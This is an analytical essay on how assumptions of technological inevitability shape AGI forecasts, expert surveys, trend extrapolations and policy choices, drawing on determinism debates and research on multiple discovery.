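# Technological inevitability as an assumption in AI forecasts and in the choice of values

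## What it means to call a technology inevitable

Technological inevitability is the idea that a technology will arrive whatever anyone decides about it. Many nineteenth-century Americans believed something similar about railways and the telegraph, commentators in the 1990s believed it about the World Wide Web, and many people now believe it about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. The belief affects what people do, whether or not it is true. A legislator who thinks AGI is inevitable has little reason to study how to prevent it, and an engineer who thinks so has one less reason to refuse to build it.

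Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) contrasts the academic consensus that societies shape their technologies with the way Senator Bernie Sanders and nearly every other influential American talks about AI, as an outside force that acts on people and to which they can at best adapt. Some of this disagreement is about facts, but much of it comes from the word "inevitable", which covers several claims that can be true or false independently of each other.

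### Four claims in one word

"AGI is inevitable" may mean that AGI is possible, that it will come eventually, that it will come soon, or that it will come in one particular form.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, calls a technology possible if it is consistent with physical laws and material constraints. To identify such technologies, he recommends what the engineer Eric Drexler named theoretical applied science, which uses established laws and computer simulations to work out how systems that nobody can build yet would behave. This method can show that a technology is possible, but not whether anyone will ever build it.

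The claim that a technology will eventually arrive is easy to make because it covers the whole future. *On Inevitability* (2026), an essay about superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), points out that human extinction is also inevitable on that timescale. The essay objects to people moving from "this will happen within a million years" to "so we may as well build it today", which is like treating the certainty of dying someday as a reason to die today. It proposes calling a technology "n-inevitable" if it is inevitable within n years, so that someone who calls AGI 5-inevitable has to defend a claim about the next five years.

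The essay argues that claims of this kind, when they specify a date, are false for AI because so few actors can move the frontier. It counts only two countries in the race, the United States and China, and two frontier companies (Google would make a third), which share a city and have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars. Having so few actors is a good reason to think that a small number of decisions matter a great deal, but a weaker reason to think anyone could get those decisions changed. The costs that keep other actors out today may also fall.

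Historians have most weakened the claim that a technology had to take the form it did. *technological inevitability* (2008), a blog post that draws on several of their books, starts with William Cronon's history of Chicago. Cheap rail transport to New York opened large markets for Midwestern grain, and traders responded with grain elevators along the lines, a grading system and a futures market. This sequence was not inevitable, since the main east-west lines could have met in St. Louis and other institutions could have handled the grain about as well. Frank Dobbin found that England, France and the United States used the same basic railway technology in substantially different ways because their policy traditions differed. Thomas Hughes found the same for electric power, where municipal politics in the three countries produced different power stations and networks. The post calls this path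 dependence, meaning that early choices or accidents make one line of development easier to continue and others harder to reach.

However, all three countries did get railways and electric power. The cases are strong evidence against the idea that a technology can take only one form, but they barely weaken the claim that it will eventually arrive. For AGI, people may care most about the form, since it includes who controls the systems and what safeguards they have.

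### Unavoidable for whom

Saying when and in what form still leaves out who is supposed to be unable to avoid the outcome. Call the outcome T, the agent A and the date t. The agent may be a person, a firm, a state or all states together. T is unavoidable for A by t if

min P(T by t | a) is close to 1,

where a runs over every action open to A and "min" picks out the lowest of the resulting probabilities. In words, T is likely to happen even if A does whatever would hinder it most. A's room for choice is the gap between the best and the worst that A can do:

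room for choice = max P(T by t | a) − min P(T by t | a).

The probabilities concern what an action would cause, not what it would be evidence of. If a leading AI firm closed its laboratory, outsiders might infer that the research had stalled and lower their forecasts. That inference does not count as part of the firm's room for choice.

Suppose T is AGI by 2040. The figures below are invented, and only their pattern matters.

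| Agent | Most hindering action | Lowest probability | Most helpful action | Highest probability | Room for choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One engineer | Resign and campaign against AGI | 0.950 | Work on it flat out | 0.951 | 0.001 |
| One leading firm | Close its AGI research | 0.91 | Spend all it can raise | 0.96 | 0.05 |
| The main states acting together | Enforce a joint limit on large training runs | 0.30 | Run a joint crash programme | 0.98 | 0.68 |

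AGI by 2040 is unavoidable for the engineer, nearly unavoidable for the firm, and avoidable for states acting together, although the event, the date and the world are the same in all three cases. An engineer who says "it's coming anyway" may be right about her own options, but she is wrong to conclude that nobody can stop it because she can't.

Having little room for choice about a technology is also different from the technology being unavoidable. If the lowest probability is near 1, the highest can be only slightly higher, which leaves little room for choice. But there can be just as little room when both probabilities are low. The same engineer may be unable to change the probability of some other technology from 0.10, so she has no room for choice even though that technology will probably never be developed.

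The hard part of the definition is the phrase "open to A". Nothing physical prevents the main states from signing a treaty tomorrow, but much of the dispute is about whether those states acting together are an agent at all, with actions of its own. *On Inevitability* maintains that the United States and China can cooperate, since neither government would gain from a catastrophe and both can foresee it equally well. Someone who thinks each side would cheat will reply that a joint limit is not a real option. That reply has force, but if every action an agent is unlikely to take is excluded from the actions open to it, then whatever anyone confidently expects becomes unavoidable by definition, and calling it unavoidable adds no information.

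Forecasters usually narrow the list of possible outcomes by making the fixed-trait assumption, which is that certain human motives or dispositions, such as competitiveness and self-interest, will stay the same over the forecast period. A forecaster who makes this assumption can grant that a treaty is physically possible and still rule it out, because the parties would have to be less rivalrous than people are. The argument works only if the trait does stay the same and keeps producing the same behaviour under institutions that reward different behaviour. Because the assumption often goes unstated, readers can easily mistake it for a fact about the technology.

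### Technological determinism

Academics debate inevitability under the name of technological determinism, the family of views that technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. The political scientist Allan Dafoe, who classified these views in 2015, noted that writers use "determinist" more often to dismiss a position than to describe their own. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* (1998) takes a typical tone when it says that among historians and sociologists of technology, ideas about necessity "are now considered laughable".

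Dafoe wanted to keep the term "technological determinism" for claims that put relatively more weight on two tendencies, technology's autonomy and its power to shape society. A person can accept either without the other, for example by believing that television remade family life but that a country could have rejected television. Only the claim about autonomy bears directly on whether a technology was avoidable.

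Technological determinism is also commonly classified by strength. *Organizing and reframing technological determinism* (Paragas and Lin, 2016) uses a definition from the literature in which hard determinism is the view that technology is a sufficient or necessary condition of social change, while soft determinism is the view that it is one key factor that may facilitate change.

Dafoe argues that determinists and their opponents can both be right because they look at different scales. Up close, a historian sees engineers and city councils making choices. Across many countries and a century, the effects of those choices may cancel out, and Dafoe proposes military and economic competition as the cause. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of scenarios about AI's future, instead credits determinism with keeping hard constraints in view, such as the energy that AI systems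 embedded in physical machines need, but argues that it understates how far institutions and interests steer what gets built.

A system's age may matter as much as scale. Hughes argued that large technical systems gather momentum, so social choices explain them best when they are young and determinism fits better once they mature. On this view, room for choice shrinks as a system grows.

In a 1994 collection of essays, Bruce Bimber wrote that he thought people were using one name for three different ideas. The Frailest Thing's *Does Technology Drive History?*, a review of that collection, gives his labels for them as normative, nomological and unintended consequence. On the normative account, technology seems to run by itself because a society judges everything by efficiency and no longer asks what else it wants. On the unintended-consequence account, technologies have effects that nobody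 foresaw or controlled. The nomological account is the strict one, and it posits a law-like relation between technological causes and social effects.

Bimber argued that only nomological (law-like) determinism should be called determinism and, after testing it on the thought of Karl Marx, that a theory of history meeting that standard would be implausible. He recommended dropping the language of determinism. The distinctions between the accounts are still useful because each describes a different obstacle to choice. A society preoccupied with efficiency has options that it fails to weigh, and one surprised by side effects had options but lacked foresight. Only under law-like determinism would a society have no options.

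The review classes the economist Robert Heilbroner's view as nomological, which is a little unfair given how much he conceded. In *Do Machines Make History?*, Heilbroner (1967) claimed that technology follows "one and only one grand avenue of advance", so that no society reaches the steam-mill before the hand-mill, or nuclear power before electricity. He argued mainly that an age can build only what its knowledge and workshops allow. A steam engine requires some understanding of how steam behaves and someone able to cast large iron cylinders accurately, which James Watt and Matthew Boulton found very difficult. Heilbroner admitted that he knew of no empirical studies on the question and offered his case as plausible rather than proved.

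Heilbroner's grand avenue describes the order in which technologies must come, such as electricity before nuclear power. It does not imply that a society with electricity must go on to develop nuclear power, and Heilbroner limited his thesis to societies that want to develop such technology. He also granted that rewards and policy influence where technology advances. Interchangeable parts failed to catch on in France and England because government interest or market demand was lacking, then succeeded in America with government support and high labour costs.

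Robert Heilbroner accepted what William James had called "soft determinism" about technology's effects. He thought the computer would produce technicians and bureaucrats, but that nobody could say whether it would produce capitalists or commissars. He concluded that determinism is a problem of a particular period, when societies have released the forces of technical change but their means of guiding those forces are "still rudimentary". If he is right, how avoidable a technology is depends partly on the institutions people build to guide it.

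### The completion conjecture

Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is the most careful statement of the claim that technologies eventually arrive. It holds that humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, as long as "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease". People who repeat the idea tend to leave out this condition. Bostrom reasons that leaving a line of research unfunded only delays the capabilities it would produce, because general progress in instruments and understanding will open an indirect route, or make the direct one so easy that "even a tiny effort" will succeed.

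Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to achieve with any amount of work. Or a technology might be within reach but never developed, even as other research continues. A permanent ban on AGI would be an example of the second, and the argument from easier routes implies that the ban would have to hold even as AGI kept getting easier to build.

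The conjecture gives no date. It also doesn't specify which technologies will be developed, because it concerns capabilities that several different technologies might provide. Bostrom adds that obtaining a capability does not mean that anyone will use it, and that the results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive and the laws in place at the time. Someone who fully accepts the conjecture can still think that AGI is avoidable for a century. People could in principle refuse to meet the conjecture's condition, but only by ending technological development in general.

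### Three ways of closing off reconsideration

Whether a technology is inevitable is a separate question from whether people believe it is, and the belief can affect them even if it is false. One criticism of the belief is that it stops people from reconsidering their values and options. This could mean that they never list an option, that they list it but dismiss it, or that they no longer want it.

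*On Inevitability* observes that organizations working on AI safety commonly announce that superhuman AI is a few years away and that their job is to make it go well, without mentioning the option of not building it. The essay argues that someone with inevitability near the centre of their beliefs "won't even consider or notice" prevention as a possibility. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) similarly argues that several camps give little attention to ordinary democratic ways of steering AI, because those who fear human extinction press for centralized control, accelerationists reject regulation, and some critical scholars regard reform as futile. Both works rely on what people write, and leaving an option out is weak evidence of having overlooked it. An organization may have considered prevention and rejected it long before writing its website.

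The dismissal of prevention is easier to document. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses the US Senate's hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, where industry witnesses often presented AI development as unavoidable and argued that laws to limit its spread were neither possible nor desirable. Senator Richard Blumenthal mentioned pausing or curbing AI but judged it unfeasible. The study attributes that judgment to a belief in inevitability, though a senator could also reach it by concluding that such a measure lacked the votes to pass. Dismissal may also be correct, since an agent has good reason to rule out prevention if the lowest probability that agent can bring about is close to 1. The mistake is to rule it out without an estimate of that probability, or with an estimate made for a different agent, as when a legislature adopts the engineer's row of the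 table.

An option that people no longer want is the hardest to recover, because it can stay on the list without anyone missing it. *Shared (Mis)Understandings* quotes Michael Rothschild, who thought capitalism inevitable, as saying that taking sides for or against a natural phenomenon wastes time and mental energy. On that view there is nothing left to evaluate. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) finds a stronger version in essays by Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. It reads both essays as presenting AGI as the natural outcome of human progress, and Amodei's as also implying that to oppose AGI is to resist moral clarity. These findings concern only two texts, and experiments would be needed to show whether readers come to want what such texts lead them to expect. The remedy depends on how the option was lost. Pointing it out may be enough for someone who never listed it,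 and a better estimate may move someone who dismissed it, but neither gives someone who has stopped wanting it a reason to look again.

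## How inevitability enters a forecast about AI

Forecasters sometimes rule out options by assumption, before readers can consider them. They do this through an instruction in a survey or a line extended on a graph, and rarely by claiming that AGI is inevitable. They usually have a sensible reason, but the result misleads people who read it as a prediction of what will happen.

A conditional forecast is a probability given a stated assumption, for example that no government restricts AI. An unconditional forecast already averages over what people may decide to do. Let R stand for restraint, a decision to delay, limit or give up a technology that someone had a strong incentive to pursue. Then

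P(AGI by t) = P(R) × P(AGI by t | R) + P(no R) × P(AGI by t | no R).

Suppose restraint has a 20% chance, and AGI by some date is 90% likely without it and 30% likely with it. The unconditional forecast is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.78, so someone who assumes no restraint and reports 90% is 12 points too high. That error may matter little to an investor, but a government deciding whether to act needs to know the 60-point difference between the two conditional figures. If the government can bring about restraint, and the figures describe what restraint would cause, then restraint would lower the probability of AGI by that date from 90% to 30%. Neither the 90% forecast nor the 78% forecast shows this effect. Even a perfect unconditional forecast can't show it, because the forecast could also be 78% if restraint made no difference.

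The 12-point error is the chance of restraint multiplied by its effect (0.2 × 0.6), so dropping the condition causes little error if restraint is very unlikely or would have little effect. Many people who drop the condition probably believe one of these things. But both are claims about politics and history, and a forecast that leaves them out gives no evidence for them.

### What expert surveys ask

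The questionnaire for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Before giving dates, respondents had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption" and to think about feasibility, not adoption. For narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, "feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced labs could manage it in under a year. Respondents were told to "ignore the question of whether they would choose to." Later questions about HLMI's effects began "Assume that HLMI will exist at some point."

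These instructions exclude human decisions about whether research continues and, later, whether to build what it makes possible. There is a good case for this, since AI researchers have no special knowledge of treaties or elections. But the first instruction is vague, so it is unclear which decisions the answers leave out. A world war clearly counts as a major negative disruption. A treaty that limited large training runs and left the rest of science alone might not, and a respondent who would welcome the treaty might not call it negative.

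*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the next round of the survey, in which researchers answering the same question in 2023 gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. Its abstract keeps the condition ("if science continues undisrupted"), but later accounts tend to omit it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, gives the 2047 date in its summary without the condition. It also describes the survey's estimate for the full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment, although respondents were instructed to consider only feasibility for that estimate too.

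That second estimate was 2116, about 70 years after HLMI, for what looks like nearly the same event. Only the HLMI question included the assumption about undisrupted science, and Grace and colleagues think it conceivable that respondents who expected major disruption gave later dates for labour. But the assumption is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the labour questions also made people think about particular jobs first, such as surgeon and truck driver, and small changes in wording move these answers a lot. Respondents who gave a probability for a fixed year put even odds of HLMI 34 years away, while those who gave a year for a fixed probability put it 17 years away. Isolating the assumption's effect would require a survey that included it for only a random half of respondents.

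Some newer surveys come closer to an unconditional forecast. In spring 2026, a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records at prediction) estimated the chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the question's wording, which does not include the assumption that science continues without disruption. The system must be commercially available, so an AGI that its developer withheld or that governments kept off the market would not count.

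The median expert gave 80%, and a median date of 2050 if it happens. The institute's heading for this result has AGI arriving "by 2050", without the "if". Put the "if" back and the chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The experts' median for the date with a 75% chance was 2065, again if AGI happens, which makes about 60% overall, so even odds come somewhere between 2050 and 2065. (Multiplying medians that may come from different people is only approximate.)

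The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts and scenarios, admitted in August 2026 that it had never been clear about whether its forecasts accounted for non-technical slowdowns. Its documentation had implied that they did, but its forecasters hadn't thought much about the matter and some had explicitly assumed the opposite. Its forecasts are now conditional on progress going "as fast as is technically feasible", which the group considers more informative than guessing at various levels of slowdown. That seems defensible, since readers can apply their own view of the politics.

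Readers may take a conditional forecast as inevitable if they don't notice the condition. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecasts that a superhuman AI researcher, roughly an AI for which a company would give up the best human research team in the world, will probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". The rest of the post's title, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", omits that condition, and many people will see only the title. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi puts the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat under 50%, and adds that timelines get longer if labs or governments act together to limit progress.

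### Extending a trend

When forecasters extend a trend, the data reflect the decisions that produced it, but there is no written instruction to check, as there is in a survey.

A simple example is the AI Futures Project's model of when AI will take over coding at the leading AI company. The model tracks "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was 2, that it would be 20 when AI took over coding, and that (uplift − 1) would double every five months. On those estimates, (uplift − 1) has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

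None of the three parameters represents money or law, but the doubling time is five months partly because companies have spent heavily on computing and governments have let them use it. If a limit on computing power lengthened the doubling time to ten months, the same calculation would give about 42 months. Anyone who extends the trend assumes that people will keep making the decisions that sustain it.

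Some of those decisions may already be irreversible. In his lecture *Reckoning with the future; and a singularity story* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argued that AI performance grows somewhat predictably with computing power and data. Companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars in facilities to train future systems, so some future progress is "already locked in".

Clark's argument is good evidence that AI will be better in a year or two, but much weaker evidence that AGI will arrive whatever anyone does. Owners can't recover the money they have spent on a data centre if they change their minds, and they want to use it once it is finished. But the spending mostly locks in the supply of computing power. Owners could use the same chips to run existing models instead of training new ones, and a government could cap training runs while leaving the data centres in place.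 Later progress also depends on facilities that companies could still cancel.

Clark claims only "some amount" of progress, and adds that slowing AI down elegantly, if that were possible, would likely be good. He then observes that no coordinated global slowdown exists and plans without one. He offers his audience a choice to "explore the future" or to "retreat from the present", by which he means ignoring what the technology implies. Neither option involves slowing AI down. Clark plainly noticed that possibility and set it aside. He may be right to, but the lack of a coordinated slowdown in May 2026 doesn't settle what states could do later.

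The same habit is easier to see over longer periods. *Why do we need social singularity?* objects that scenarios in which humanity gradually loses control to AI extend technical and economic trends but assume that social attitudes will stay as they are. The feedback in these scenarios always makes matters worse. One model that the paper cites explicitly assumes no external disruptions apart from limited resources. But a slide towards catastrophe would probably change the attitudes that sustain it, leading to strikes, protests and new political parties, some of which would alter its course. This is a fair objection to a forecast, but a writer who intends a scenario as a warning may leave out the opposition because the aim is to provoke it.

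### From "not yet" to "eventually"

Leaving the date out of a forecast can also make human decisions seem irrelevant. Tech Brew (2025) reported a survey in which 51% of AI researchers agreed that AI research will inevitably lead to AGI and 24% disagreed. The question gave no time limit. Given unlimited time, anything with some chance of happening each year can seem bound to happen eventually, so restraint seems only to delay it.

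Let pᵢ be the chance that AGI arrives in year i if it has not arrived before. The chance that it arrives within n years is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

With a constant yearly chance of 3%, the chance over a century is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. Suppose instead that the yearly chance halves each decade, so it is 3% in each of the first ten years, 1.5% in each of the next ten, and so on.

| Time allowed | Constant 3% a year | 3% a year, halving each decade |
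|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 26% | 26% |
| 50 years | 78% | 44% |
| 100 years | 95% | 45% |
| No limit | 100% | 45% |

In the right-hand column, the cumulative chance of arrival never reaches 46%. Arrival becomes certain only if the sum of the yearly chances grows without limit (leaving aside any year in which arrival is certain). A constant 3% chance adds three points to that sum every year, so it grows without limit. The halving chances add 30 points in the first decade, 15 in the second and 7.5 in the third, and their sum never exceeds 60.

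So the claim that AGI will come "eventually" depends on how its yearly chance of arriving changes over time. Bostrom's argument that general progress keeps opening easier routes is a reason to expect that chance to hold steady or rise. It might fall if a ban became a norm, or if other technologies met the same needs and the funding went elsewhere. Forecasters should also revise their estimates if AGI doesn't arrive. If they had put the chance at 3% a year and AGI had not arrived after 80 years, the most likely explanation would be that the estimate was too high. And anyone who thinks there is a 10% chance that AGI is impossible cannot consistently give it more than a 90% chance of arriving over any period. These points don't make the halving pattern more realistic than the constant one, but they do mean that "eventually" needs an argument beyond the passage of time.

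### The assumptions behind the curves

In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), Mark Fisher and John Severini think that disagreement about AI's future has less to do with AI than with history. They divide the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AGI to change society profoundly, and sceptics. Strong transformationalists consider the change certain, while weak ones consider it only likely. Weak sceptics are willing to make long-term predictions about technology but dispute the rate or the model. Strong sceptics doubt that such predictions mean anything, or think that nearer-term ones deserve more attention.

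The inventor Ray Kurzweil is their main example of a strong transformationalist. Kurzweil grants that any single technology follows an S-curve, growing fast and then levelling off, but argues that each gives way to a steeper successor, so that technology as a whole grows exponentially. He traces this pattern back to the Big Bang and forward to a merger of human and machine intelligence in the mid-2040s. Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, replies that this overall growth may itself be one large S-curve, and that we may be in the middle of it.

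The usual formula for an S-curve shows why they have trouble settling this:

x(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))).

Here L is the ceiling, k the growth rate and t₀ the midpoint. Well before t₀, the exponential term in the denominator is so large that the 1 hardly matters, and x(t) is almost exactly L·e^(k(t − t₀)), a pure exponential. Early data therefore fit both curves and are of little use for estimating the ceiling. Modis himself has had trouble estimating ceilings. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at around 72%, but Fisher and Severini put American use at about 92% and rising. Neither man's equation includes a term for human decisions.

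A forecast that makes modest claims may also inherit strong assumptions. Bostrom rejected Kurzweil's style of argument and relied on expert surveys instead. In the best known of these, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016), the median estimate was even odds of high-level machine intelligence around 2040–2050. Fisher and Severini object that only 31% of those invited replied and that about 68% of respondents came from conferences run by the pollsters, so the answers may repeat the beliefs Bostrom wanted to avoid. This is plausible, but they don't show that it happened. Grace and colleagues later surveyed researchers who had published in one of six leading AI venues and got a similar date, which suggests that recruiting from those conferences doesn't fully explain the earlier result.

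According to Fisher and Severini, the camps disagree on three non-technical questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology and how anyone would recognise it, what time frame suits a technological prediction, and whether innovation will outpace its bottlenecks. On the third question, they cite economists who found that research productivity may be halving about every 13 years. They conclude that someone who expects AGI soon needs favourable answers to all three questions, and that someone who calls it inevitable has to be certain of those answers. A person who is 90% confident of each answer, given the ones before it, is only about 73% confident of all three.

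Fisher and Severini probably overstate it for short-range forecasts. If AGI means a system that performs certain tasks, nobody needs to settle whether it is "really" intelligent, and a forecast for 2030 doesn't need a theory of history. The question about pace also looks more empirical than it did in January 2025. Lifland and colleagues cite an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI itself. The three questions leave out whether people will choose to build AGI, which is odd in a paper about inevitability. Fisher and Severini do discuss people's motives elsewhere, arguing that companies and states that believe AGI is inevitable will race to build it first, which could make the belief true.

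### Popper's argument

If future technology depends on ideas that nobody has had yet, perhaps nobody can forecast it. Karl Popper made a similar argument about history in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, and that nobody can predict this growth by scientific methods, because knowing today what we will discover tomorrow would mean we had already discovered it. He concluded that nobody can predict the future course of history, insofar as it depends on new knowledge.

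Alasdair MacIntyre later illustrated the second step with the wheel. Someone in the Stone Age who predicted its invention would have to explain what a wheel is, and explaining that would amount to inventing it.

Popper's argument rules out forecasts that rely on the content of future discoveries. The Stone Age forecaster can still predict that somebody will find an easier way to move heavy loads, because that describes a goal and leaves the method open. AGI is a goal of this kind. In 1983 the writer Vernor Vinge argued that the process leading to superhuman intelligence could not yet be predicted but was also "not important". He dismissed the process too quickly, because someone who doesn't know the method can't be sure that one exists or how hard it is to find. This uncertainty is a reason for wide error bars, but Popper's argument still permits probabilities. The argument matters more if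 AGI needs a new idea than if known methods and more computing power will be enough. It doesn't particularly help the sceptics, since an unforeseen discovery could just as well bring AGI sooner.

Popper accepted conditional predictions, which say what will happen if certain conditions hold. One of his complaints about grand theorists of history was that they mistake trends for laws and overlook the conditions on which a trend depends. A forecaster who extends a five-month doubling time into the future without asking who will keep paying for the growth makes the same mistake.

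### Putting choice back in

Sarma and colleagues think decision-makers underuse forecasts partly because forecasts don't show how decisions change outcomes. An official who learns that an event has a 20% chance still knows little about whether a given policy would change that chance. They recommend conditional questions instead, such as how timelines would shift under different levels of investment or diplomatic strategies.

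The simplest version is a paired conditional forecast, in which the same people estimate the probability of AGI by a date with restraint and without it. Existing surveys have done parts of this. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey wave in which the panel estimated risks under specified scenarios of AI progress, which let the institute partly identify the added risk from rapid progress. Those scenarios specified the speed of progress rather than a decision about it, but the same method could be used for decisions. AI Impacts asked researchers how much less progress there would have been over the past decade with half the funding. Its 2023 respondents thought that funding and the other four inputs on the list had all contributed substantially, though the many answers of exactly 0% or 100% suggest that some had misread the question.

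A conditional forecast can misstate the effect of restraint, because the worlds in which restraint happens may differ from the rest in other ways. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI is equally likely to be on a fast or a slow path, and that restraint would cut the chance of AGI by 50 points on either path, from 95% to 45% on the fast one and from 55% to 5% on the slow one. Suppose also that governments mostly act when they are alarmed, so restraint has a 40% chance on the fast path and a 10% chance on the slow one. A forecaster who gets all of this right will report a 37% chance of AGI given restraint and 71% without it. The difference is 34 points rather than 50 because restraint happens mostly on the fast path, where AGI was already more likely.

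To estimate the causal effect of a decision, the question has to specify who acts and when, and give a reason for acting that is unrelated to how AI is developing. These conditions make the question more artificial and harder to answer. Forecasters can also include the decision in the model. The AI Futures Project now explicitly simulates the leading company's training run, partly to predict the effects of policies that reduce available computing power.

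Scenarios can also branch on decisions. The group's *AI 2027* tells one story up to a fork, then gives two endings: the leading American company either keeps racing or slows down. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the group saw no good scenarios that tried to play events all the way through. The successor to *AI 2027*, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is described by the AI Futures Project as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. Readers may dispute the length of the delay, but it clearly depends on a decision.

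Making forecasts conditional on people's decisions makes them harder to produce and to use. *Plan A* took most of a year to produce. Ten yes-or-no decisions give 1,024 combinations, so a forecaster has to pick a few, and a detailed story about one of them can seem more likely than it is. Checking is also slow, because a forecast can't be scored if its condition never comes true. If restraint has a 20% chance, about four in five forecasts conditional on restraint will be void, and forecasters will get the least practice on the option that people try least often.

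The forecaster also has to choose the branches, and will leave out any decision they haven't thought of. The University of Sussex's *Sussex academics challenge tech‑driven futures in a UNESCO think‑piece* (2026) summarises a proposal by Adrian Smith and Andy Stirling to explore more varied technological pathways and let more of the public help choose among them. This would probably turn up options that specialists miss, but it would also add still more branches.

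Sarma and colleagues would spend less effort on estimating exact probabilities and more on preparing for futures that are plausible, serious and neglected, as defence planners do for a war over Taiwan. This approach suits an agency whose job is to respond to events, but a government that could change whether AGI arrives still needs the pair of numbers, at least for the one or two decisions it controls. Whoever publishes those numbers should state the condition in the title.

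## Evidence that technologies arrive whatever anyone decides

Leaving people's decisions out of a forecast would do little harm if those decisions rarely changed which technologies humanity ends up with. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that humanity's choices now will barely affect which technologies it develops or in what order, and that it will develop them "in roughly the same way" regardless. The essay compares civilization to a stream that barriers can delay but can't keep from reaching the valley floor. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil founded Mechanize, a startup that works on automating jobs, and they stand to gain if readers agree, since the essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. The essay is also the clearest recent version of a case that sociologists began making a century ago.

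Barnett and colleagues argue from history that the technology tree is "discovered, not forged". Each invention depends on earlier ones, and nobody chose the dependencies. People had to learn to grind lenses before they could build a telescope. Like Heilbroner's point about the hand-mill and the steam-mill, this establishes only the order in which technologies can arrive. To argue that the outcome is also fixed, they add that inventions tend to appear soon after they become possible, often in several places at once, and that societies with no contact end up with the same basic technologies. They also argue that attempts to ban powerful technologies fail, and they attribute the absence of human clones to how long cloning would take to bring benefits.

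### Multiple discovery

In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France worked out the same process for smelting aluminium without knowing of each other. Ten years earlier, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray had filed papers on almost identical telephones on the same day. Sociologists call it multiple discovery when two or more people independently make the same invention or finding at about the same time.

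William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas's 1922 paper *Are Inventions Inevitable?* listed nearly 150 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Ogburn thought inventions were more or less inevitable. According to *Social Change*, a 1924 analysis of his theory, he reasoned that culture must follow its own laws because it has changed enormously since the last ice age while human bodies have barely changed. He also held that a large enough stock of materials and ideas makes inventions inevitable.

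Robert Merton went further and argued that multiple discovery is the normal pattern, and that discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining. He thought most of those would have been multiples too if the other researchers hadn't stopped when somebody published first. The historian John Hedley Brooke counts scientists' concern for priority among Merton's more plausible arguments, since people don't usually race unless they think someone else might win. That concern is decent evidence about what scientists expect. But counting single discoveries as interrupted multiples makes Merton's thesis hard to refute, because they then support it just as actual multiples do.

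Independent discoveries of the same thing, which Merton (1963) calls multiples, can be years apart. *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* includes cases where a scientist unknowingly repeated what someone else had found years before. In Merton's collection of some 260 multiples, the discoveries came within a year of each other in about a fifth of cases and ten or more years apart in about a third. A ten-year gap matters a great deal to a forecast that a technology will come by 2030, though hardly at all to a claim that it will come eventually.

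Lists of discoveries that several people made independently don't show how common they are, because nobody collected the discoveries made only once. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that estimate the rate. In a 1966 survey, 1.2% of academic scientists said that somebody had already beaten them to their current project. If they were on average halfway through, about 2.5% of projects end that way. Structural biologists deposit their protein models in a shared databank before publishing, so two researchers could count duplicated efforts directly. They found a rate of 2.9%. Formal disputes over who invented something first involve only about 0.02% of American patent applications. Part of that gap may be due to the rules. As INSEAD Knowledge points out, science lets several teams share credit for a discovery and the patent system doesn't, so an inventor who hears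 of a rival has more reason to drop out early.

Clancy then considers what would happen if the discoverer gave up. If somebody else has a chance q of making the discovery each year, the chance that nobody has made it after 20 years is (1 − q)²⁰. If q is 2–3%, this is between 54% and 67%, so the typical paper would probably stay unwritten for two decades. If q is 10%, which Clancy tries for important work, the chance falls to 12%.

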